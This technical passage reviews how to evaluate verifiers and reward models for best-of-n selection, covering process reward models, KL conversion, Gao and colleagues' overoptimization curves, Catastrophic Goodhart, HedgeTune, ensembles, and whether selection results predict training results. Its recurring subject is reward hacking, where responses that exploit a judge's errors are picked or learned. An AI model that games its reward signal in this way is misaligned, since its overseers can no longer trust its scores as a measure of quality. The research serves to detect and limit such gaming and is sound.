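Zhang and colleagues also varied the training labels. People labeled the steps in one dataset, and a language model labeled them in another. For the third kind, Monte Carlo labels, a model finished the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A Monte Carlo label therefore records whether the model could still reach the right answer from that step, which it may do even if the step is wrong.

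| Selector | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 66.2 | – |
| 7B verifier, Monte Carlo labels | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| 7B verifier, language-model labels | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| 7B verifier, human labels | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| 7B verifier, Monte Carlo labels from the older Math-Shepherd data | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scores steps | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, scores whole solutions | 68.9 | 38.9 |
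| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scores steps | 69.3 | 78.3 |

The verifiers in the second, third and fourth rows rank in opposite orders on the two tests, but their selection results are very close. Human labels trail Monte Carlo labels by one point, and two thirds of that gap comes from one test set, Minerva Math. The verifier trained on the Math-Shepherd data did worst on both tests, so good selection does not always go with poor step checking. The comparison at 72 billion parameters is more convincing. The two models differ by only 0.4 points in selection, but the one that scores steps has twice the F1 of the other.

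Zhang and colleagues also tested verifiers on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Pooling their figures shows that the verifier trained on Math-Shepherd data found the error in 4% of these solutions and the one trained on human labels in 33%. Their two final models, trained only on solutions where the Monte Carlo and language-model labels agreed, found it in 56% and 66%.

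Zhang and colleagues' explanation for the weak results is that developers who tune verifiers on best-of-n results end up with verifiers that mainly check the answer. Four publicly released verifiers gave the final step, which usually contains the answer, the lowest score in more than 40% of responses. This would sometimes happen by chance, especially in short solutions, but the researchers' own verifiers did it much less often on the same responses, so chance can't be the whole explanation.

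A team that cares about the reasoning therefore needs a step-level test as well as the selection test, and should read E and C separately. On ProcessBench's hardest problems, the verifier trained on Math-Shepherd data passed 95% of correct solutions but found the error in only 4% of flawed ones. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also reports that flawed solutions are generally harder to catch than correct ones are to recognize. For multi-step agents, *GPRM* (2026) uses Agent Error Bench, which tests whether a model can find the earliest critical error in a sequence of actions. A team can also have people mark the first wrong step in a few hundred of its own model's responses, including enough with correct final answers to show whether the verifier catches bad reasoning that reaches a right answer.

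### When the cue does not matter

The controls are useful even to someone who only wants better answers for users, because they may show that a word count or a vote would produce the same gain without a judge. That person can reasonably consider the reason for a gain irrelevant. A judge that picks long answers improves the product if longer answers are better there, and if users see only the final number, an error in the steps does them little harm when that number is right.

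The reply holds only while the prompts and the sampling model stay the same. Picking the longest of eight responses helped on technical questions but not on the WebGPT questions, so a judge that relied on length could lose its gain when users start asking different questions. It can also lose its gain if a new sampling model pads its answers, because longer answers would then no longer tend to be better.

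A verifier that checks steps fairly well can still lose its advantage over the majority answer when a larger model writes the responses. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beat the majority answer by 1.4 points on responses from the 7-billion-parameter model, but trailed it by 0.3 points on responses from the 72-billion-parameter model. With the larger model, it still beat the majority answer on five of the seven test sets, but trailed by 8.5 points on MMLU STEM, which consists of multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues think the verifier may be too small for the larger model, which is consistent with the effect of relative size on the maths problems in JETTS. A team that upgrades its sampling model should therefore repeat the comparison with responses from the new model.

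## Reading the curve when the judge's score rises and quality falls

The subset weights let us plot the average judge score and average quality of the picks against n. The judge score never falls as n grows, but quality may keep rising, level off, or peak and then fall. When quality falls while the judge score still rises, this is overoptimization, which many papers call reward hacking. The judge can still be useful in that case, but only if n stays near or below the peak.

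### What the shapes can show

Judge scores and reference marks usually have different units. To plot them together, the tester can subtract from each its average for a random pick and divide by its standard deviation among responses to the same prompt. Quality normally still rises less than the judge score. Under the normal model with a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, the picks at n = 64 are 2.34 standard deviations above average in judge score but only 1.17 in quality. This gap widens with n even though the judge makes the same kind of error at every n. A growing gap is therefore weak evidence of overoptimization, and a falling quality curve is much stronger evidence. Some researchers nevertheless use the area between the curves to summarize a judge.

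When quality levels off, the perfect selector's curve helps show why. If that curve is flat too, there are no better candidates left to find. If it is still rising, the judge's scores no longer help pick better candidates. In that case, if the judge score has also levelled off, many candidates probably tie for the top score. If the judge score is still climbing, the judge is rewarding something other than quality.

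A single prompt can't show any of these shapes reliably. Gao and colleagues print the answers picked for a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. At n = 10, the pick was "A sponge", with a judge score of 0.23 and a reference score of 0.48. At n = 30, it was a vague sentence about stirring liquids, with a judge score of 0.65 and a reference score of −0.15. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, it was a description of a tornado, with a reference score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was a pothole, with a reference score of 0.55. The judge score rose or stayed level at every step, while the reference score fell and then rose. Only the average over many prompts gave a smooth curve. The large reward model used as the reference rated the pothole above the sponge, so it made mistakes too.

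### Converting n to KL divergence

Raising the number of candidates, n, from 4 to 64 changes the picks a great deal, while raising it from 1,004 to 1,064 hardly changes them. Researchers therefore often plot the curves against the KL divergence between the picks and ordinary responses, which is log n − (n − 1)/n. For large n this is close to log n − 1, so each doubling of n adds about 0.7 nats.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Square root of KL |
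|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

The KL formula is exact only when the judge's scores never tie, which also requires that the sampling model never writes the same response twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that in general it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the judge prefers one of them. Selection can at most double the probability of the preferred answer, so the KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n. The formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n.

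Beirami and colleagues also proved a bound on the error. If no single response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 64 and δ equal to one in a million, that is less than 0.01 nats. The formula is therefore safe for answers of several paragraphs, where an exact repeat is very unlikely, but not for answers of one word or one number. Ties between different responses also reduce the true KL divergence. If a judge gives every response the same score, the choice is random and the KL divergence is zero at every n.

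### The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted

The standard measurements of overoptimization come from experiments by Gao and colleagues. They replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. They trained judges with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized against each judge by best-of-n selection and by RL.

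Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and measure quality from the average of a random pick. Two simple formulas fitted the results:

gain from best-of-n = d × (a − b × d)

gain from RL = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the judge and differ between the two methods. In the best-of-n formula, a is the rate at which quality first rises, and b is the strength of the effect that eventually lowers it.

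Under the normal model, gain plotted against d is almost a straight line, which makes d a convenient unit. This is because the gain is proportional to the expected maximum m(n), which is about 1.3 × d for every n from 4 to 1,024. b measures how far the real curve bends below that line.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, that is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats and n of about 147. The gain there is 1, compared with 0.64 at n = 4, 0.90 at n = 16 and 0.99 at n = 64, so 16 candidates get 90% of the maximum gain with about a ninth of the samples. Past the peak, the gain declines slowly, to 0.95 at n = 1,024 and 0.66 at n = 60,000. With these constants, stopping early or overshooting by a moderate factor loses very little of the gain. Other judges can have a much steeper decline.

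Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment to n = 60,000, where the formula predicted the results well. This is good evidence that the formula describes their setting, because a flexible formula chosen after seeing all the results could have fitted almost anything. They had no such success with the judge score, which grew roughly in proportion to d but not closely enough for a straight line to predict it.

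The RL formula peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for the very start of training, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They kept it because the alternatives with a finite slope extrapolated worse or needed another constant.

RL also used far more KL divergence than selection to get the same improvement. With selection, KL divergence from the sampling model grows only with log n. Each RL step starts from the model that the previous step produced, so KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A KL divergence of 10 nats after RL is therefore not comparable to 10 nats after selection. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted quality against judge score. RL initially needed a larger rise in judge score to reach the same quality, but its quality peaked higher.

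Larger judges did better. With the amount of data fixed, a and b changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and b fell as the judge grew, so larger judges allowed more selection before quality fell. More training data also raised the peak and reduced the decline, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size hardly beat chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to quality, but training once on 8,000 different ones improved it substantially.

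The size of the sampling model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from better responses, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The comparison covers only two sizes and does not extend to models that try to exploit the judge. Gao and colleagues did not think their models could do that, and warned that the fits may fail for models that can.

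The gold reward model's labels contained no disagreement, and it had the same kind of architecture as the judges, so its preferences may have been easier for them to learn than people's. The shapes of the curves are likely to carry over to other settings, but the constants probably won't.

### Why quality can fall

Under the normal model, average quality can't fall as the judge's score rises. Gao and colleagues derive an equivalent result for a judge score that equals quality plus independent normal noise. If the noise and quality have equal variance, each extra point of judge score corresponds to half a point of quality on average. More noise lowers this rate but can't make it negative. For quality to fall, the judge's errors must be either rare and large or more common among bad responses.

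*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes what happens to average quality when only responses above some judge score are kept and that threshold rises without limit. If the judge's errors are independent of quality and their distribution has a light tail, meaning that extreme values become rare very quickly, the average quality of the kept responses grows as far as the range of quality allows. If the errors are independent of quality but their distribution has a heavy tail, heavier than that of quality, the average returns to that of the sampling model, because the highest scores then belong to responses with the largest errors, and those errors carry no information about quality.

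Independent errors can thus undo the whole gain, but in the limit of large n, the picks are worse than random only if the errors favour bad responses. Suppose one response in a hundred has a flaw that makes the judge rate it above all unflawed responses, and among the rest, the within-prompt correlation between judge score and quality is 0.5. The table gives the average quality of the picks, in standard deviations above the average unflawed response.

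| n | Chance of a flawed response among the n | No flaw exists | Flawed responses are average | Flawed responses are one standard deviation below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 64 | 47% | 1.17 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.41 | 0.11 | −0.82 |

The last column is calculated as follows, using n = 64 as an example. The chance that no candidate is flawed is 0.99^64, or 53%, and the selected response then has an average quality of 0.5 × 2.34 = 1.17. In the other 47% of cases, the judge selects a flawed response with a quality of −1. The overall average is 0.53 × 1.17 − 0.47, or about 0.14. Average quality peaks at n = 13 and falls below that of a randomly chosen response well before n = 256. If only one response in a thousand had the flaw, the peak would move to about n = 80.

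The usual checks would barely detect this flaw. If the judge scores flawed responses four standard deviations above its average for the others, the within-prompt correlation over all responses is still 0.42. Only 2% of random pairs include a flawed response, so accuracy on pairs hardly changes either. Selection with a large n is a much more sensitive test because it tends to pick the responses that the judge overrates. It also makes the cause easier to find. The tester can sort the picks at the largest n by reference mark and read the worst 50, which will often share a fault.

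Such errors are likely when selection reaches responses unlike those the judge learned from. For example, a judge might be trained only on answers that improve with length. It learns that length is good, and selection then picks answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues, who give this example, think errors of this kind caused most of the decline in their own curves. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier gave very high scores to some wrong solutions, which fits the same description.

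It is less certain how heavy the tails are in practice. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores a reward model called Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for text that would get an extreme score, and found only sequences so improbable that a model would need an enormous KL divergence to produce them often. This is reassuring about the two reward models they tested, but a sample of 16,000 contains few of the rarest errors. Kwa and colleagues also concede that real errors are probably not independent of quality, and the table shows that dependence can do more damage than the size of the errors.

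### How much selection the training data can support

A judge with more training data should tolerate stronger selection, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much. Aouad and colleagues derived one and tested it. They consider a judge trained on M comparisons and a policy that may move at most K nats from the sampling model. The largest gain that any such policy can achieve is about

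σ × √(2 × min(K, log(p × M))),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality. The constant p is the share of all possible responses that would be candidates for a given prompt. It represents how much the comparisons made on other prompts help with this one.

The formula combines two limits. If quality is normally distributed, raising its average by t takes at least t²/(2σ²) nats, so K nats allow a gain of at most σ√(2K). The second limit comes from the training data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and only about 2pM of those suit the prompt. Nothing in the data distinguishes the remaining responses, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than the best of about 2pM normal draws, which is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above average.

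Aouad and colleagues also showed that a policy can come close to this limit. Their policy compares every pair in a set of √(2M) responses to rank the whole set. The gain then follows the same formula with the square root of M in place of M, so the lower and upper limits differ by a factor of at most about √2 when M is large. Noisy labels change the constant in the formula but not its form.

The limit levels off when K passes log(pM) but does not decline. It applies to the best possible use of the data, and a real judge may do worse than the limit as selection gets stronger. The theory therefore explains why more selection stops helping. Quality then starts to fall because of errors in the judge's highest scores.

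In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, stood in for people. The judges were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so judges trained on more data also saw more prompts. The researchers measured the peak height of each judge's quality curve on 128 new prompts.

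Each fit used ten judges and expressed the peak as a constant plus a multiple of some function of M. The table gives the share of the variation in the peaks that each of four such functions explained under best-of-n selection.

| Judge and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, no noise | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |
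| 1.7 billion, noisy | 96.3% | 95.7% | 74.3% | 51.1% |

The gain clearly grows with the logarithm of M, not with M itself. The evidence that it grows with the square root of log M is weaker. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root is almost a straight line in log M over that range, so the two functions are hard to tell apart. The square root fit significantly better for the larger judges without label noise, but the difference was not statistically significant for the smallest judges. All the fits were looser when noise reversed a third of the labels.

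Aouad and colleagues also replaced best-of-n with a weighting that approximates the ideal outcome of RL with a KL penalty, and got nearly the same fits. They did not train a language model on the judges' scores or use human preferences, and they list both as future work.

Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in step with log(pM). For best-of-n selection, K is about log n − 1, so n should be about 2.7 × p × M. A team with 10,000 comparisons would stop at n of about 270 if p = 0.01, and at about 26 if p = 0.001. Nobody knows p for a real judge, and Aouad and colleagues treat it as a stylized quantity, so the formula can't give a team its first value of n. It is more useful for updating one. If a team has measured the peak for its present judge and then collects ten times as much training data, the new peak may be at up to ten times the old n. The lower limit, which uses the square root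 of M, suggests a factor of about three.

Adding comparisons raises the limit on the gain only modestly. If p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by 41%.

### Choosing n

The direct way to choose n is to measure the quality curve on the product's own prompts and stop at the peak. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this point the hacking threshold. Their method for finding it, HedgeTune, needs a set of responses with both judge scores and reference marks, collected once. It replaces each judge score with its rank u, the share of responses that score lower. Then it looks for the n at which

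the average over all ranks u of quality(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n − 1) = 0.

The left side is the rate at which average quality changes with n. A small increase in n raises the weight n·u^(n − 1) of a response at rank u only if u is above e^(−1/n), which at n = 64 means the top 1.6% of responses. Average quality rises with n as long as the gain from giving these responses more weight exceeds the loss from giving the others less, and it peaks where the gain and loss are equal.

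For ordinary best-of-n selection, a tester who has computed the subset estimator can find the peak by taking the highest point on the curve. The equation mainly saves calculation when the selection rule has a setting that varies continuously. Both approaches still need reference marks. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger language model or a larger reward model could supply them, but then any error that the reference shares with the judge will move the apparent peak to the right.

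The quality curve can turn more than once, contrary to a theorem that Khalaf and colleagues use to support the method. The theorem says that, for any bounded measure of quality, the curve either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. Suppose the half of responses with the lowest judge scores are wrong, the next 49% are right, the next 0.99% are wrong and the top 0.01% are right. Accuracy is then 49% at n = 1, 92% at n = 7, 6% at n = 500 and 99% at n = 50,000. The curve does have at most one turning point if quality rises and then falls only once along the judge's ranking, as in the example of the 1% flaw. Many real judges may come close to that pattern, but plotting the whole curve is safer than trusting the first solution of the equation.

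Some curves fall from the start, so the best choice is n = 1, which is no selection. Others fall and later rise, so a poor result at n = 4 doesn't rule out a gain at n = 64.

### Softer selection

Another way to limit the loss of quality is to keep n the same and rely less on the highest score. Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one, with probability proportional to e^(λ × judge score). With λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and with a very large λ the highest-scoring candidate is nearly always picked. The best λ is the one at which quality and judge rank are uncorrelated among the picks.

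In one experiment by Khalaf and colleagues, the judge agreed with the reference on most of 60,000 responses to one prompt but ranked the top few percent in reverse. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10% more quality than ordinary selection once n reached about 50. They also trained small judges on comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. In this experiment, soft selection with a well-chosen λ and ordinary selection with a well-chosen n both reached the peak quality and avoided the decline.

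Lowering n takes less compute than softening the selection, and sometimes works better. In the earlier example with judge scores of 3, 5, 6 and 8, soft selection from all four candidates raises quality from 0.60 to at most 0.64, at a λ of about 0.65. Ordinary selection from two candidates gives 0.68 with half the samples. Soft selection still makes sense when a system has to draw many candidates for some other reason.

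The best λ can also depend on the kind of error the verifier makes. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on robots, with a verifier choosing among 75 candidate actions. It measured how often the robot completed its task safely and how often it broke a constraint. Soft selection helped modestly, but no setting was best on both measures for every type of verifier error. A team that tunes λ on one set of tasks has reason to check it again on others.

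Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which sets the number of candidates for each prompt to one plus a Poisson random number with mean μ. It comes very close to the best trade-off between judge score and KL divergence, within 0.007 nats when judge scores are uniformly distributed, so it approximates ideal KL-penalized RL with little compute. It does not correct the judge's errors, and its quality curve also peaks and then falls.

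### Ensembles and penalties

A team can instead change the score before it selects. An ensemble combines the scores of several judges so that a high score from one judge is not enough to put a response at the top. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, with different random starting values and a different order of examples. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

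"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tested best-of-n up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats from the original policy, with a quarter of the training labels made wrong in some runs to imitate human disagreement. Quality did not fall over this range when answers were selected by the ensemble's lowest score, or by its average score minus a penalty for variance among its members. Selecting by the plain average still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. At the largest n, quality was up to about 30% higher with ensembles than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy.

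Averaging the five models' scores protects less against overrated responses than taking the lowest score. Suppose each model overrates a different 1% of responses by ten points. The average still gives 5% of responses two undeserved points, which may be enough to win. The lowest score gives none, because the other four models don't share the error. But if all five overrate the same 1%, the lowest score is inflated too, and the ensemble doesn't help. Models that start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same data probably share many errors. Coste and colleagues still found large benefits from ensembles, which suggests that in their setting the harmful errors differed between models. An ensemble of five also needs five scoring calls per response, whereas reducing n saves calls.

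Other methods penalize responses that are unusual for the sampling model, on the grounds that a judge's scores are least reliable for them. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that best-of-n selection with an ideal n can be optimal under strict conditions on how well the sampling model covers good responses, but that it overoptimizes when n is large. They propose a selection rule that keeps the distribution of picks close to that of ordinary responses. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026), the same Block, argue that this rule is too conservative because it penalizes all unusual responses equally, including good ones.

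Yu and colleagues instead compute a separate penalty for each response. They train a small network on ordinary responses to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. The network predicts poorly for responses unlike those it was trained on, and they subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from the judge's score. For responses from Llama-3.2-3B, the table gives the highest accuracy at any n and the accuracy at n = 512.

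| Selector | GSM8K, peak (%) | GSM8K, n = 512 (%) | BigBench-Hard, peak (%) | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak by three points. The small network had learned from GSM8K training prompts, so this was its easiest test. BigBench-Hard contains other kinds of reasoning questions, and on those the reward model's picks were almost never right at n = 512.

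The last row shows the results of picking the response with the smallest prediction error and ignoring the judge score. On BigBench-Hard at n = 512, this method was right twice as often as the combination, so adding the judge made the picks worse. On GSM8K, the judge added only about a point. Most of the improvement therefore came from avoiding unusual responses rather than recognizing good ones. A tester who adds such a penalty should also run it without the judge, as another selector that cannot assess quality.

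## How well selection results have predicted results after training

Developers would like to replace a training run with a selection test because the test takes much less compute. To find out whether they can, researchers have to use the same judges both ways. They measure each judge's selection gain on responses from one starting model, train a separate copy of that model on each judge's scores, and evaluate the trained models with the same reference they used in the selection test. If selection predicts training results well, the judges with the largest gains will produce the best models.

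Such studies are small because training is expensive, so their correlations are imprecise. With ten judges, a correlation of 0.85 between selection and training results has a 95% interval of about 0.47 to 0.96. With thirty judges, the interval would be about 0.71 to 0.93.

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, on seven sets of tasks. The average quality of a reward model's picks correlated at 0.87 with its average score on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of fixed responses. Such a benchmark can therefore predict selection well across reward models of very different strength, but the comparison involved no training, so it doesn't show whether selection results predict results after training.

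Four studies include training. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models for *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) used published ones for *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. The other two are Frick and colleagues' experiment on Chatbot Arena and a set of PPO runs by Malik and colleagues.

| Study | Judges used in training | Training method | Quality after training |
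|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Scores from another of the ten reward models |
| Kim and colleagues | 10 for one starting model, 9 for another | PPO | Right answers to 500 maths problems |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Direct preference optimization | Votes on Chatbot Arena |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Average over nine sets of tasks |

All the judges that supplied rewards in these studies learned from labelled data, so the results may not carry over to prompted language models, whose scores tie more often and follow a different scale.

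### Judges that differ only in label errors

Wen and colleagues trained their ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, on about 105,000 comparisons, and reversed a different share of the labels for each one. They then treated each of the ten in turn as the reference and the other nine as judges, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination they measured

(quality after optimizing against the judge − starting quality) ÷ (quality after optimizing against the reference − starting quality).

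With best-of-n selection, this ratio is the judge's recovery. With PPO, it is the gain from training on the judge divided by the gain from training on the reference. Wen and colleagues call it an estimate of regret, although a high value is good.

The experiments used selection with n = 1,280 and PPO without a penalty on KL divergence. The goal was to find measurements of a judge that take little compute and would predict the two ratios. The table gives Spearman correlations, which show how similarly two measurements rank the judges.

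| Measurement of the judge | Correlation with best-of-1,280 results | Correlation with PPO results |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the pairs in RewardBench | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Accuracy on one sampled pair per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy on all ten pairs among five sampled responses | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Recovery at n = 5 | 0.666 | 0.670 |

Judges' accuracy on RewardBench's pairs predicted the results of best-of-n selection better than the results of training. Wen and colleagues expected this because selection is a more local and stable form of optimization. But the difference disappeared when they tested the judges on sampled responses instead.

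The recovery at n = 5 is direct evidence that a small selection test can predict training. The test predicted the PPO results as well as it predicted the results of much heavier selection, but no better than accuracy on the same five responses did. Its lead over accuracy on a single pair was 0.03, while the PPO correlations varied by 0.02 to 0.05 when the researchers redrew the test responses. This experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer a selection test to a simple accuracy test.

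That is what the normal model predicts. Under that model,

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the within-prompt correlation, which also equals the recovery. A judge with r = 0.5 is right on two thirds of pairs. Accuracy and recovery must therefore rank judges in the same order. Reversing labels at random may produce judges that roughly follow this model, and a selection test would then have nothing to add.

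Selection should be more informative when a judge makes unusual errors at its highest scores. Wen and colleagues found signs of such errors when they plotted quality against the square root of the KL divergence. With the reference trained on the original labels, quality hardly fell as selection got stronger. With a reference trained on data with 15% of labels reversed, quality fell noticeably for nearly every judge. Some combinations of judge and reference had similar accuracy but very different curves, so accuracy alone would not have predicted the decline.

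The same ten reward models were used in both cases, so whether the curve falls depends on the reference as well as the judge. Wen and colleagues do not report whether the combinations with falling selection curves also did badly under PPO. That comparison would show whether the shape of the curve helps predict the results of training.

One study found that selection and training depend on different parts of a judge's ranking. Accuracy at telling middling responses from poor ones better predicted selection results, while accuracy at telling very good responses from middling ones better predicted PPO results. The study's explanation is that PPO pushes the model further than selection does, so the judge increasingly has to rank responses that are already good.

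Accuracy on separate kinds of task also predicted selection results better than training results. Accuracy on maths pairs correlated at 0.61 with selection results on maths prompts, the highest of the five kinds of pair tested. It correlated at only 0.15 with PPO results on maths prompts, compared with 0.31 for accuracy on safety pairs. PPO trains one model on all the prompts at once, so what the model learns on one kind of prompt can change its answers to another. A judge's gain on maths may therefore be a good forecast of its value for selecting maths answers but a poor forecast of how much maths a model will learn from it.

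The exact correlations in this study deserve little weight. In a separate experiment on the KL penalty, Wen and colleagues used the same reward models and again set the penalty to zero, but the correlation between accuracy and PPO results was 0.484 instead of 0.610. They do not explain this difference, which is almost as large as the gap between the selection and training correlations in the main experiment. The 90 combinations also come from only ten PPO runs, because each trained model appears in the results for every reference.

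The penalty experiment gives a second reason for caution, because it shows that a measurement can order the judges fairly well overall and still be a poor way to choose the best one. A moderate penalty raised the correlation to 0.669 but made it less likely that the most accurate judge produced the best model. Wen and colleagues scored this as one divided by the rank of the model trained on the most accurate judge, averaged over references. Always picking the best of nine judges would score 1, and picking at random would score 0.31 on average. The score fell from 0.52 without a penalty to 0.38 with the strongest penalty in the table, not far above chance.

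Real judges differ in more than the share of wrong labels. Wen and colleagues also varied the size of the underlying model and the part of the data the judge learned from, but they tested these differences only with best-of-n selection. Accuracy predicted selection results much less well for judges that had learned from different data.

### Published judges on maths problems

Kim and colleagues used 14 published reward models, of which nine score whole solutions and five score each step. Their reference was whether the final answer was right. They drew 1,024 responses to each of 500 competition problems and fitted the best-of-n formula from Gao and colleagues to the accuracy of each judge's picks. They then summarized each curve in one number:

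γ = area between the judge's curve and the perfect selector's curve ÷ area under the perfect selector's curve.

The judge's curve and the perfect selector's curve both show the gain over a random pick, plotted against the square root of the KL divergence from 0 to 2.44, the value at n = 1,024. A perfect selector has γ = 0. If the judge's curve stays below the perfect selector's, γ is one minus the ratio of the area under the judge's curve to the area under the perfect selector's. This is roughly one minus the judge's average recovery across all strengths of selection.

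γ measures how much of the possible gain a judge misses, whether because it judges poorly at every n or because its curve falls at large n. Kim and colleagues call γ the degree of overoptimization, which is misleading because a judge that picks at random has γ = 1 even though its curve is flat.

They then trained models with PPO. γ explained more than 70% of the variation in the trained models' accuracy. The table gives their figures for the ten judges they used to train MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, a maths model.

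| Judge | γ | Best-of-64 accuracy (%) | Accuracy after PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM 7B, scores steps | 0.42 | 56.2 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scores steps | 0.46 | 52.8 | 30.2 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.60 | 46.0 | 29.4 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 0.74 | 39.6 | 28.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 39.4 | 28.8 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.78 | 37.8 | 27.2 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.80 | 35.6 | 29.2 |
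| Llemma-7B-PRM, scores steps | 0.89 | 32.2 | 27.4 |
| Beaver-7B-v2.0-reward | 0.97 | 29.6 | 26.8 |
| OpenAssistant Pythia-1.4B | 0.99 | 26.2 | 26.0 |

Best-of-64 accuracy and accuracy after PPO have a correlation of 0.85 in this table. In 38 of the 45 pairs of judges, the judge with the higher best-of-64 accuracy also produced the better model after training. The order was reversed in six pairs, and one pair tied. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting model and nine judges, the correlation was again 0.85. This is the clearest of the four pieces of published evidence that selection results can predict training results.

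The differences between judges were much smaller after training than in selection. The best and worst judges were 30 points apart in selection, but their trained models were at most 4.2 points apart. For each 10 points of extra accuracy in selection, accuracy after PPO rose by about 1.2 points with the Mistral model and 1.9 with the Llama model. InternLM2-7B trailed the best judge by 10 points in selection but matched it in training. Eurus ranked seventh in selection but produced the fourth-best model.

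Differences this small are hard to measure on 500 problems, where 4.2 points is 21 problems. The order of neighbouring judges after PPO could easily be due to chance. The overall pattern is less likely to be due to chance because it appeared with both starting models, although the two experiments shared seven judges.

The PPO runs also used conservative settings, with very small updates, a KL penalty and two passes over 30,000 prompts. They show that selection predicts the results of light training but provide little evidence about long runs, in which the model may learn to produce responses that the judge overrates.

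γ is hardly better than a single selection result for this purpose. It explained about 75% of the variation after PPO with the Mistral model, compared with 72% for best-of-64 accuracy. With the Llama model, the figures were just over 80% and 72%. Computing γ takes more than 500,000 scoring calls per judge, 16 times as many as best-of-64 on the same problems, so most testers would do better to spend the extra calls on more prompts.

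Across all 14 judges, γ and best-of-64 accuracy on the same 500 problems have a correlation of −0.99. Kim and colleagues also present this close match as evidence for γ, but it arises largely because n = 64 is one point on the curve that γ summarizes. Gaokao-math, a set of 390 problems translated from the Chinese college entrance exam, provides a fairer check. There, γ from the original problems still explains about 89% of the variation in best-of-64 accuracy, which suggests that a judge's selection results on one set of maths problems carry over to another.

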